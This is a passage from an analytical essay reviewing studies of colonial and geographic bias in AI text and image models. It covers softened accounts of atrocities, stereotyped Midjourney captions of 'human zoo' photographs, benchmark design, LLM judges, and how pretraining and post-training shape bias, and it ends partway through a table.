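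The answers about development are easier to check, because anybody can see whether a name appears in a text. On the difference between the "developed" and the "underdeveloped" world, none of the four chatbots mentioned the theory, associated with the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney, that colonial extraction caused Africa's underdevelopment. None of them mentioned Samir Amin or Frantz Fanon either. Across all 16 answers about development, Dambisa Moyo's *Dead Aid* came up once, in an answer from Claude, as a sign that people disagree about aid. Four answers are very few, though. If each had a one in four chance of mentioning Rodney's theory, all four would still omit it about

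$$(3/4)^{4} \approx 32\%$$

of the time, assuming the answers were independent.

The omission of African theorists is selective if the chatbots cited Western economists but no African ones, which would show a hierarchy of credit. If they named hardly any theorists, the omission mostly reflects the style of chatbot summaries. The ideas in those summaries still have sources, though, and McKenna and Tshuma trace them to the World Bank and mainstream development economics. They also note that models can write about African thinkers when asked, so at least some of the omission isn't due to missing information.

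A small interpretive study like this one can show that a pattern occurs and describe it well enough for others to count, but it can't establish how common the pattern is or what causes it. McKenna and Tshuma call their findings suggestive rather than definitive, which seems right.

### Softened atrocities

A coder has a firmer basis for judging accounts of historical events than a story about a school-leaver, because historians have often established who did what to whom. For *Preserving Historical Truth*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 disputed events from 45 countries and wrote two short accounts of each, one based on mainstream scholarship and one on a documented distortion. They turned every event into eleven tasks, such as writing a textbook chapter, a museum label or a social media post. Three LLM judges then decided whether each answer was closer to the scholarly account.

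When the prompts were neutral, a majority of the judges rejected 10.6% of answers from Grok-3-mini and 31.6% from Mistral 7B, with three other models in between. The judges sorted these failures into four kinds: endorsing the distortion, softening or omitting the worst facts, treating both accounts as equally valid, and admitting the truth with minor faults. Softening or omission was the most common overall. It made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, or about 6% of all its answers. Ortu and colleagues give the examples of a genocide described as "population displacement during conflict" and a state-made famine described as "agricultural difficulties".

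Outright endorsement was rare. The paper puts it at under 1% of the failures in one place and 1.6% to 16.2% in another. The other three categories add up to 99.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, which fits the lower figure.

The models produced more distortion when asked for social media posts, museum labels and debates than when asked for fact checks and textbook chapters. Some of this follows from the formats, since an 80-word label has to omit most things and a debate has to argue both sides. When the researchers explicitly asked for the distorted version, the models supplied it in 81% to 97% of answers, but this reflects compliance with instructions more than how the models represent the past by default.

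The judges gave the same score for the kind of failure, the feature that matters most for framing, only 59% of the time. Their separate estimates of GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate ranged from 8.3% to 28.2%. No historian helped write the reference accounts, and most of the sources were Western or in English.

The benchmark is also only partly about colonialism. Germany and Russia each account for about 15% of the events, mostly because of Nazi and Stalinist propaganda, and there is no separate figure for colonial events. The models did badly on Guinea, a former French colony with little documentation, but also on Estonia and Croatia. A version limited to colonial massacres, famines and land seizures would be easy to build from the same template and far more useful here.

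*Whose story wins?* (Pelevina and Mervaala, 2026) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral with prompts in Finnish, Swedish and English to name the main colonialist actors in the Nordic countries and the Arctic. The chatbots mostly listed states, along with the Lutheran church and sometimes mining companies, and described the forced assimilation of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and northwestern Russia. The answers largely covered the facts but left out most of what the Sámi thought or did about it, and only DeepSeek mentioned groups that had resisted.

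The question may explain part of this, since it asked for a list of colonizers. But the pattern held elsewhere in the study. Answers about NATO included Sámi perspectives when the question mentioned Indigenous peoples and mostly omitted them when it didn't. Some answers that did mention Indigenous peoples framed them oddly. One from Mistral presented NATO's arrival as a way for Indigenous communities to gain access to services and markets, implying that they wanted both, and others listed Indigenous peoples beside oil companies as obstacles to climate policy.

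Pelevina and Mervaala revised their prompts as they went to draw out rival accounts, and did not compare the answers with a fixed standard. This method works well for finding framings but doesn't reliably show how often they occur. Also asking "How did the Sámi respond to Swedish and Norwegian rule?" would show whether the chatbots lacked this history or had only left it out.

Asking a model questions in a local language doesn't necessarily elicit the views of the less powerful side. For *ChatGPT's interpretation of contested memoryscapes favours the voice of current governments*, González Cantera and Bonacchi (2025) asked GPT-4o about memorial sites connected with dictatorships in Spain, Argentina and Chile. Its answers tended to favour government-aligned views, and far-right rhetoric was more evident in Spanish than in English.

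### Captions for "human zoos"

Images have no verbs, so they need a different kind of coding. One solution is to have a model describe the image in words. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *'We can see a savage'* with 100 photographs of what historians call human zoos. In these shows, promoters in Europe and the United States displayed colonized people to paying crowds in mock villages, often beside animals. The shows began in the 1870s, and the last one in Belgium took place in 1958. The researchers uploaded the photographs to the image generator Midjourney and used its "describe" function, which turns an image into text that a user can reuse as a prompt.

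They collected 3,839 captions. The percentages are based on the first 2,000, twenty for each photograph. A caption could fall into several categories.

| Harm | Share of captions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | 54.5% | Kanak people from New Caledonia become an "African family" |
| Essentialism | 41.6% | "Tribal warriors" |
| Othering | 28.4% | "Barbarians", "cavemen" |
| Infantilization | 26.8% | Adults become "children" |
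| Dehumanization | 11.1% | People become monkeys or dogs |

About one caption in ten had at least three of these at once. One caption suggested that a 1958 photograph from Brussels, in which a Belgian crowd feeds a Congolese girl over a fence, showed a scene of inclusivity. Others called a kidnapper a "caretaker" or described captives as dancing, celebrating or posing of their own accord. A simple agency count would score these descriptions of captives well because the captives are doing things, even though the captions falsely give them a freedom that their captors had taken away.

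These results are ugly, and calling people dogs is clearly offensive without any statistics. The percentages are less solid, because one researcher did the coding, though all six agreed on the categories. Some categories are also very broad. "African" and "traditional" count as essentialism, and any wrong guess about where people came from counts as erasure, although the photographs seldom showed who they were. Midjourney also made many plain mistakes with these old pictures, such as identifying the director of the Berlin zoo as Robert E. Lee.

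Nobody has tested Midjourney on a set of comparison photographs, such as Bavarian farmers at a fair in 1900. If it described the farmers just as badly, most of the erasure would be ordinary error. If it named the wrong village but never described the farmers as "savages" or animals, the colonial reading would hold. That reading seems much more likely to hold for dehumanization than for erasure.

Midjourney's filters rejected 34 of the 134 photographs tried, so the rates describe only the 100 it accepted. In 17 of those, the original caption was visible. Midjourney's captions for one of the 17, which shows people from what is now Gabon, closely resembled the historical text and repeated the word "savages". In such cases, the model may have copied the language from the image. Alenichev and colleagues think colonial descriptions spread into the training data through newspapers, museums and jokes,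 but say they can only speculate about the route.

### Sora's New Zealand

Midjourney's images have drawn similar criticism. Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) recalls its global-health scenes of white saviours and suffering Black and Brown people. In *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias*, the political scientist Olli Hellmann (2025) asked OpenAI's Sora for scenes from New Zealand's past, from the 1700s to the 1860s. He kept the prompts short and open to see what the model would add.

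For "New Zealand in the 1700s", Sora produced a steep forested valley in golden light, with a few Māori figures as decoration. It showed no food gardens and no *pā* (fortified Māori settlements). Hellmann compares the result with nineteenth-century paintings that made the country look empty and available. For "a Māori in the 1860s", Sora produced a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak. European photographers sold many portraits like that and often supplied the props. The portrait shows no sign that Māori fought colonial forces over land and sovereignty in that decade.

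Both pictures have some basis in fact, since forest did cover much of the country and men did sit for such portraits. The objection is to the selection, and Hellmann strengthens it by reporting that the same prompts repeatedly produced nearly identical images. A romantic valley would be a reasonable picture of 1700s New Zealand, but if a hundred images all showed one, Sora's output would be limited to a single version of the place.

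As with the captions, comparisons would show how much of this is colonial. The prompt "a settler in the 1860s" might also produce a sepia studio portrait, because slow cameras kept photographers in studios and those are the pictures that survive. "England in the 1700s" might also produce a golden valley, but if that valley had farms, churches and people at work, the emptiness of the New Zealand one would be hard to attribute to Sora's default landscape style. A coder could then count gardens, buildings and people at work in a few hundred images of each place, which would be tedious but wouldn't require a theory of Orientalism.

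## When is a measured difference evidence of a historical hierarchy?

Suppose a model is given two press releases. In one, Denmark's statistics office reports that the Danish economy grew by 4% last year, and in the other, Chad's office reports the same about Chad. The model's output labels Denmark's figure "official data" and Chad's "an estimate to treat with caution". This is bias by the equal-treatment baseline, because the releases differ only in the country's name. It may well be accurate by the real-world baseline, since a statistics office in a very poor country usually has less money for surveys and has to guess more. It probably also matches the published record, in which economists often warn readers about figures like Chad's and rarely about Denmark's.

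An audit that reported only that the model trusts Chad less would let everyone keep the opinion they started with.

### What each baseline is good for

Equal treatment is the easiest standard to test, because the tester doesn't need to know the truth. It works best when the evidence is in the prompt. If the statistics offices of Chad and Denmark publish the same sample size, method and margin of error, a model that still rates Chad's figures as less reliable is responding to the country's name, which comes close to Fricker's testimonial injustice. The standard works badly when the countries differ in a way that matters to the question. For example, a traveller who asks about malaria should get different answers for Chad and Denmark.

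Most users want answers that match the real world. Checking whether an answer does requires a trustworthy measurement, and none exists for many of the qualities in the country rankings, such as whose people are "smarter".

The published record is the right baseline for testing whether a difference came from a model's training text and whether the model amplified it. When that text is secret, researchers need a substitute, such as Wikipedia. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) matched the claims in models' answers to English and local-language Wikipedia, and concluded that for certain countries the models left out knowledge that no one had presented in English. The published record is a poor standard of fairness, however, because a model that exactly reproduced Dickens's contempt for the Inuit would meet it.

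Models should rank well-supported science above local belief. If a model described insulin and a herbal tea as equally valid treatments for type 1 diabetes, someone could die, so a test that penalized a model for preferring insulin would be a bad test. Some people object to testing for knowledge hierarchies at all for this reason.

But this is an argument for ranking claims by their evidence, regardless of who holds them. Inuit reports about Erebus came from people who knew the area. Communities that live on bitter cassava worked out how to remove the poison long before chemists could measure it. Weavers in Jugihati are the authority on what they call their towel.

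A more radical reply is that the standards of evidence are also part of the hierarchy, because they favour claims that somebody measured, wrote down and published. This is partly right, since a claim can be well tested without being documented. The sensible remedy is to test more local claims. People still need some standard of evidence, for example to identify cassava recipes that could kill them.

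### Other explanations for a gap

Former colonies are on average poorer than the countries that colonized them, and less has been written about many of them. If a model does worse on former colonies, the cause may therefore be income, population, the volume of text, language or recency.

A lot of evidence supports income as an explanation for differences between countries. In the image collections that *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* examined, a country's share of the captions had a correlation of 0.78 with its share of world GDP. In a separate sample, the leading countries varied by language, and the American share fell from 20.0% in English to 8.5% across French, German, Spanish and Japanese. But the ten largest economies accounted for more than half of the captions in those four languages. Income per person explains less. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support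 for climate action* (2026) found smaller errors for richer countries, but income explained only 11% to 27% of the variation, depending on the model.

Among languages with at least one language model, the number of speakers accounts for only about 30% of the variation in how many models there are, according to *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026). Latin, Old English and several Sámi languages have more models than their numbers of speakers predict. The Nordic states once tried to stamp out the Sámi languages, and the paper credits European support for minority languages with their better position now, so present policy can evidently outweigh a colonial past.

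Recency can cause a measured difference and is easy to overlook. South Sudan became independent in 2011, so older pages describe the region as part of Sudan. A test built on recent events will also favour places whose news reaches the web quickly.

Researchers can hold language fixed by comparing Spanish-speaking countries. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested whether ten models knew which words people in each country use for everyday things. A car, for instance, is a *coche* in Spain and a *carro* in much of Latin America. When the models chose from a list, nine of the ten did best on Spain, and all ten did worst on Chile.

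Spain, the colonizer, came first, but the other results fit a colonial ranking poorly. Chile has the fourth-largest volume of text of the 21 countries. Although Equatorial Guinea, a Spanish colony until 1968, has the least text, it came third on average when the models chose from a list, but last when they answered yes or no about one word at a time. Kawasaki's explanation is that its vocabulary is close to Spain's, which helps with a list, while yes-or-no answers depend more on the amount of text. That is plausible, but 21 countries are too few to confirm it. Because Spain is the only colonizer in the sample, nobody can separate the effect of having been the colonizer from the effects of its other characteristics.

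### A matched comparison

A better design would pair each former colony with a country that was never colonized but has a similar income, population, volume of text, main language and mix of old and recent pages. Suppose that models answer questions about all former colonies 12 percentage points less accurately than questions about other countries. Researchers then find six good pairs, with these invented results:

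| Pair | Former colony | Never colonized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 68% | +6 |
| 2 | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| 3 | 66% | 65% | −1 |
| 4 | 58% | 63% | +5 |
| 5 | 71% | 74% | +3 |
| 6 | 64% | 65% | +1 |

The average difference is 3 points, so most of the original gap went away with matching. To see whether chance could explain the rest, the researchers can ask how often a total of 18 points or more would turn up if the sign of each difference were random. Six signs can fall in $2^6 = 64$ ways, and three of those give at least 18:

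$$\frac{3}{64} \approx 4.7\%$$

That figure covers only gaps in the predicted direction. Including equally large gaps in the opposite direction doubles it to 9.4%, which is weak evidence. Adding questions would make each row more precise, but making the test much stronger would require more pairs.

The 9 points that disappeared are harder to interpret. If colonial rule made a country poor, and poverty kept its people from publishing, matching on income and text removes the effect the researchers want to find. Matching on present conditions shows whether models treat equally documented countries differently. To estimate the whole effect of colonial rule, researchers should match only on things it could not have changed, such as geography.

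*The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa on Trust* (2026), which is not about AI, tries to follow that rule. It compares former British and French colonies and controls for factors such as whether a country has a coast. It also controls for religion, which is doubtful because missionaries often worked under colonial protection. Comparing kinds of colonial rule avoids the need for countries that were never colonized, which are scarce.

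No published study appears to have tested language models by comparing matched countries, although the data exist. *Contextual Factors Behind Income Inequality* (2026) uses a ready-made variable that records whether each country was colonized, and by which major power.

The closest attempt to trace a measured difference to imperial history is *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026). Fukui measured how many tokens models need per written character in 45 scripts. Limbu, a script from the eastern Himalaya, needs 31.7 times as many as English. Fukui then tested whether imperial intervention reduces the number of speakers, leading to less web text and therefore less efficient tokens. After controlling for speakers and web text, Fukui found no detectable direct effect of empire (p = 0.39). The estimated effect through speakers and web text was 0.29, but the more cautious of two 95% confidence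 intervals included zero (−0.04 to 0.67).

Fukui calls the evidence suggestive, but even that may be too strong. Small peoples were easier to conquer, so having few speakers may be a cause of imperial intervention as well as a result. The 31.7 figure also overstates the disadvantage to Limbu users, because one Limbu character often stands for a consonant and a vowel together. Comparing total tokens across translations of the same document would have been fairer.

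### Survey answers that move with the format

Many audits give a model a questionnaire written for people, then compare its answers with each country's. Khan and colleagues tested whether this works, using five models and 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its full text. Neither change affects what a question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries among human respondents. (The comparison is a little harsh, since a country's average over many people varies less than a single respondent does.)

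The same happened in a hiring task. Models rated cover letters rewritten in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, on six cultural dimensions. Requiring the models to give reasons first significantly changed the ratings on three dimensions. So did casting the model as a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a particular country, the opinions of people from other countries were still a better guide to that country's opinions than the models' answers were.

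The distance between a model's answers and a country's survey results can be misleading even when the answers are stable. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave nearly every country similar scores, close to the middle of each scale. If a model gives every country about 50, its answers will look accurate for a country whose true score is 52 and inaccurate for one whose true score is 80, even though it hasn't distinguished between the two.

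Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such tests are worthless, and some patterns are more consistent than others. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mapped bias towards countries on several tasks. On credibility, the bias favoured Western industrialized countries and went against Africa, while Latin America was mostly neutral. The map was different for a task about breaches of international law, but the maps were similar whether the prompts were in English, Russian or Chinese. A finding about credibility may therefore hold across languages without applying to other topics.

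### Tests with a home country

The test itself can favour some countries. For years developers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as a standard measure of general knowledge, and they often machine-translated it to test other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators examine 2,850 MMLU questions. The annotators judged that 28% required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. Of the culture labels they gave these questions, 86.5% were Western, and most of the Western ones concerned the United States. For example, one question is about who votes in American elections, and it still tests knowledge of the United States when translated into Yoruba.

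Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest, and compared both rankings with the ranking on all 2,850 questions. The models moved 7.3 places from their overall ranking on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the rest. These figures appear to be totals for all 14 models, averaged across languages. In the languages with human translations, no model moved more than three places.

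Some of the change in model rankings would have occurred without any cultural effect. The sensitive questions make up little more than a quarter of the full set, so the ranking on them would differ more from the overall ranking than the ranking on a larger subset would, even if they had been picked at random. They also come mainly from the humanities and social sciences, where some models are stronger. Comparing them with random sets of the same size and subjects would show how much of the change is cultural.

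Scoring rules can also favor one country's conventions. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* classified spellings, dates, times and units in 11 text benchmarks and found that between 62% and 94% were in American forms. It then rewrote correct answers to a reading test called DROP in other valid forms, such as a different spelling or date format, and only a third still counted as exact matches. The sample was small, and the true loss could be from 36 to 92 points, but a model could clearly lose marks for writing "colour".

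Tests for bias have the same problem. After English, most of them cover languages of economically developed countries, according to *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025). Translating an American test into other languages keeps its American stereotypes. For *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025), 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived. Each of the resulting 304 stereotypes is labeled with the regions where people recognize it, and the labels cover 37 regions in total. The writers still translated between languages through English, and none of the 16 languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa.

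Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *SESGO*, built a Spanish test of 4,156 prompts for Latin America. They adapted about 40% from an American test and wrote the rest themselves, many of them around sayings such as "Indio comido, indio ido", which accuses Indigenous people of eating and leaving without thanks. Each prompt describes two people and asks which of them did something. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The score combines mistakes with their direction:

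$$\text{bias score} = \pm\sqrt{(1-a)^2 + (F_T - F_O)^2}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, $F_T$ is the share of answers that wrongly disfavour the marginalized group, and $F_O$ is the corresponding share for the other group. The sign shows which group the answers wrongly disfavour more often.

GPT-4o mini scored 0.042 on ambiguous prompts translated from the American test, close to the ideal of zero, but 0.196 on the full set, so the translated test missed most of the problem. This seems to be mainly because the translated test left out xenophobia, with local wording explaining little of the difference. The model scored 0.514 on xenophobia, but only 0.050 on racism and 0.069 on class, where many prompts were also local. (Two captions in the paper appear to be swapped, but the text makes clear which results are which.) All the xenophobia prompts were new because the American stereotypes about migrants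 did not fit a region where the migrants are often Venezuelan.

The formula is itself flawed because it counts errors as bias even when they are equally common for both groups. A model that was wrong half the time about each group would score 0.5.

### Can one model mark another?

Audits of free text now rely heavily on LLM judges, and the Bengali study showed how much two judges can disagree about the same answers. The usual remedy is to combine several models' judgments by vote, which works only if the models make different mistakes.

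Fukui's study contains a useful check on that. It put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems to four models from four companies, which got between 74.5% and 81.5% right. If their errors had been independent and every question equally hard, the number of questions that all four got wrong would have been about

$$3000 \times 0.255 \times 0.206 \times 0.185 \times 0.188 \approx 5$$

The actual number was 172. Some of these may be faults in the answer key, since many concern whether a script was "used for religion", which historians can dispute. Even so, agreement between models is much weaker evidence than agreement between people who learned about a subject in different places. A vote among LLM judges needs to be checked against human coders who know the region, using the same kind of text and the same language as the main results.

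### Two objections to the categories

Most of these audits score whole countries, and critics can fairly say that this repeats a colonial habit. European governments drew many of the borders, often around peoples who had little to do with one another, and governed each territory as a unit. A score for "Nigerian culture" averages over speakers of hundreds of languages. A model could answer questions about Lagos well and questions about the rural north very poorly, and still get a respectable score for Nigeria. Kawasaki concedes that treating countries as uniform overlooks differences between regions and between town and countryside.

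The right unit of comparison depends on the claim. Colonial powers governed territories, so a test of how their rule affected the published record can reasonably start with territories. Passports, school systems and trade statistics are also national. The objection to comparing countries is much stronger for questionnaires about values and customs, where researchers should sample communities or regions and report the spread within each country along with the average.

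Another objection is that tests built on postcolonial theory find what they assume. For example, in *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) asked four models, in seven languages, to write debates between an expert from a "modern" group and one from a "stereotyped" group. The models had to choose both groups from a list of five: Western, Arab, South Asian, Indian and African. In English debates about terrorism, they gave Arabs the stereotyped role between 89% and 99.5% of the time.

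No model could answer "neither", so the test was bound to find a stereotyped group. The prompt is also close to a question about which group is stereotyped, so a model's answer of "Arabs" may only describe a prejudice found in its training data. The results repeatedly list 0.0% for South Asians, although the paper's text describes stereotypes about them, which suggests a fault in the labelling or in the list of groups. Shahid's score for writing about the Middle East can be criticized on similar grounds, because it can penalize a description regardless of whether it is true.

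In defence of this method, the prompt required the models to give some group the role but let them choose which. Random choice would have given each group 20%. The choice also changed with the language. In debates about religion, Llama 3 gave the stereotyped role to Arabs 94.8% of the time in English, but to Indians 62.1% of the time in Hindi. The prompt therefore did not predetermine the result. The differences between groups and languages are meaningful, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often models stereotype anyone unprompted.

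### A test that could fail

The comparison of the two press releases could be expanded into a proper experiment. The researchers would first state their baseline, which is equal treatment when the evidence is the same. They would take a few hundred real statistical reports, change only the name of the country, and ask models how much to trust each one. The countries would come in matched pairs, as in the table above, and would include some poor countries that were never colonized and some rich ones that were. The prompts would be in English, French and Arabic, each written by people who use that language at work.

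Each prompt would run at least twenty times at the model's normal settings, with several wordings and a neutral option. At least two statisticians from the countries concerned would mark each answer with the names removed. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, so that nobody can pick the wording that gave the most striking result.

The plan should also list results that would count against the theory. Such tests can produce surprises. When AlDahoul and colleagues made models choose who should get a paper, the large ones favoured the South. Here, a model might rate all the reports as equally credible. Or it might discount Ethiopian reports as much as Chadian ones, even though Italy occupied Ethiopia for only about five years and France ruled Chad for about sixty. In that case, the model would probably be reacting to poverty or to ideas about Africa in general, and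 a country's own colonial history would explain very little.

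## Are the training data the whole cause?

Suppose an experiment like that one found that models really do discount Chad's statistics. The obvious explanation would be the training text, since a model has to learn somewhere that Chadian figures are doubtful. Many engineers would look no further, because they think a model simply reflects its data. Others think developers' choices add to the inequality or determine whom it hurts. The disagreement matters for the inheritance claim, because if a company's tuning created a gap last year, the colonial record can't fully explain it.

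### A blurred photograph of Barack Obama

The best-known public argument about this took place on Twitter in June 2020. PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred pictures of faces, had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE relied on a collection of mostly white faces, and he wrote that with a collection from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team (Synced, 2020), replied that she was sick of this framing and wrote, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

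The Gradient, an online magazine, collected the exchange. LeCun went on to take a more moderate position than in his first tweet. He listed five causes of bias: the data, the features a system looks at, the model's architecture, the objective it trains on, and how people deploy it. But he thought data had become the main cause, because modern networks learn features that engineers used to design by hand. In his view, choosing one general-purpose network over another doesn't by itself favour any group of people.

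PULSE doesn't fit either side's account perfectly. It never recovers the original face. It searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate, and returns one that looks like the blurred picture when shrunk. Millions of faces might pass that test. In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), the artist Mario Klingemann describes starting the search from different random points, with the same StyleGAN and the same blurred Obama. He got more non-white faces. So StyleGAN could draw them despite its training data, and PULSE's way of searching had helped to keep them out of sight. (Klingemann also warned against judging an algorithm by a few samples.)

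A year later, Hooker (2021) gave the classic statement of the design view in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*. She agrees that data matter but argues that data and design together produce harm. She compares training to building a house with a fixed number of bricks. Engineers normally use the bricks to improve average accuracy, and a group that seldom appears in the data hardly affects that average. A design change can therefore do a lot of damage to that group with little effect on average accuracy.

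One of Hooker's examples is compression, in which engineers delete some of a model's weights or store them less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues found in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) that compression barely changed overall accuracy but caused a disproportionate number of errors on a small set of examples, often ones with underrepresented features. Hooker also cites research in which a privacy technique that adds noise during training reduced accuracy most on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African American English.

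She also argues that changing a model's design is often more practical than rebalancing a huge dataset. Rebalancing requires engineers to know in advance which groups to look for and to label all of them, which is often impossible. If everyone calls bias a data problem, the people who design models can also treat it as someone else's responsibility.

These examples all depend on unequal data. If every group had been equally common and equally easy to learn, there would have been no rare group for the compressed model to perform worse on. Hooker's evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that design matters, but it doesn't show that design produces such gaps by itself.

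### Watching a bias appear during training

The strongest recent evidence for the mirror view comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved throughout training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The largest model had 13 billion parameters (weights).

The tests use pairs of English sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and another that calls them diligent. As in the test of RoBERTa, the bias score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, so 50% is neutral. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, the score rose most steeply during the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82%, of pretraining. The model acquired most of its basic ability to predict English over the same period. The overall score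 then changed little during the rest of pretraining and post-training.

To see whether the preferences matched the training text, the researchers measured how often words occurred together in it. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(u, v) = \log \frac{p(u, v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

Here $p(u)$ and $p(v)$ are the chances that a passage contains each word, and $p(u, v)$ is the chance that it contains both. Suppose "Italy" and "lazy" each appear in 1% of passages. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01% of passages. If they appear together in 0.02%, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is positive. For each pair of sentences, Yahia and colleagues compared the PMI for the stereotyped word with the PMI for its opposite.

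The more the text leaned towards the stereotype, the more the model tended to as well, after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training, was consistently significant in both families from step 2,000 onwards, and lasted through post-training in OLMo 2.

Unlike most correlations, this one leaves little room for other causes. A model starts with random weights, and at step 2,000 it has been trained only on text, so any stereotype of Italians in its outputs must come from that text. The mirror view is right about where the content of a stereotype comes from.

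The early date may not apply to knowledge hierarchies, however. Stereotypes are common in training data, so a model encounters them early and often. Hooker cites research showing that networks learn rare and difficult material later in training. A model might therefore associate a nationality with laziness long before it learns what weavers in Jugihati call their towel, if it ever does. A developer who stopped training early to save money would then have a model that had learned the stereotype but not the weavers' word.

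### When the recipe changes

If text teaches the stereotypes, different text should change them. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with 1 billion parameters each, which other researchers had trained identically except for the mix of data. The models came out much alike overall, and the differences followed no simple rule:

- Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both of the study's tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. But it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two.
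- Mixing two collections, Dolma and DCLM, gave a StereoSet score of 63.49% when DCLM made up three quarters of the text. Dolma alone scored 60.97% and DCLM alone 61.92%, so the mixture was worse than either ingredient.
- Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as rated by a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one web collection and lowered it by 1.85 points on DCLM. On StereoSet, the same filter raised the score for both.

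The filter result is tempting evidence that a design choice has no fixed effect and depends on the text it meets. But part of it may be luck. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The CrowS-Pairs scores of these ten had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Comparing two separately trained models combines the noise of both, so a typical chance difference would be about

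$$\sqrt{2} \times 1.21 \approx 1.7$$

points. That is nearly the whole of the 1.85-point drop. The 3.70-point rise is harder to dismiss, at a little over twice the typical chance difference. The calculation is rough, since the ten models were less than half the size of the 25, but each recipe had only one training run in the comparison. Several seeds per recipe would show whether the filter really works differently on different text.

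The random seed affected scores within categories far more than overall scores. The ten models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.94 points, while their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.44. That is 14 sentence pairs out of 72, so the category is probably small. An auditor who tested only one of these models could easily have reported a serious bias about appearance, or hardly any, depending on the seed, although nobody would call a random seed a cause of prejudice.

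The similarity of the 25 models is also weaker evidence about the role of training data than it seems. All the recipes drew on large, mostly English collections, so comparing them tests only a narrow range of data. A model trained mainly on text written in Dakar might differ a good deal from all 25.

### What later training leaves in place

Yahia and colleagues then asked whether post-training replaces the associations or leaves them where they were. They altered the activations of small models from three families. Adding noise to the word that names the group, such as "Italy", disrupts the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. The researchers restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the preference returned:

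$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{restored} - \text{noisy}}{\text{clean} - \text{noisy}}$$

Each term is the strength of the preference in one run. In an invented example, if the preference is 0.20 normally, 0.05 with noise and 0.17 after the repair, the effect is 0.8, which means that activation matters a lot. Activations from before post-training worked about as well in the finished model as its own did, and vice versa. This suggests that post-training mostly kept the internal representations behind the stereotypes, though it changed the strength of the stereotypes somewhat. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

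*Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of dialect prejudice, points the same way. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues showed models tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, then compared how likely the models were to describe the writer with various traits and jobs. Training Llama 3 8B on people's preferences between answers hardly changed the model's associations with the dialect, whichever of three methods they used. Translating the preference data into African American English didn't remove these associations either, and fine-tuning the model on example answers beforehand made them harder to shift. Associations with explicitly named racial groups shifted more easily than associations with a dialect.

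### What later training changes

Both studies measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence or word. Post-training appears to have a much larger effect when researchers measure how models answer questions and carry out tasks.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. One test used transcripts of a game in which a player describes a secret word without saying certain related words. The players were English speakers from the United States, India or Nigeria. The model read the conversation and had to guess the word.

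Before post-training, the models got about 5% to 8% of the words right, and accuracy differed by about one point between dialects. Fine-tuning on example answers raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points on American conversations, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between dialects reached 17.1 points. Preference training, the step after fine-tuning, changed much less.

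Fine-tuning may not have created the gap. Before fine-tuning, the Mistral model guessed only 8% of the words, so it couldn't have shown a gap of 17 points, however unequal its knowledge was. It may already have understood Americans better but been too bad at the game for anyone to notice. In that case, the inequality came from pretraining, and fine-tuning turned it into a difference that users would feel. Everyone gained from fine-tuning, including the Indian speakers.

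That explanation is less plausible for the opinion results. Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer Llama 2's answers were to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries.

| Compared with | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
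| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
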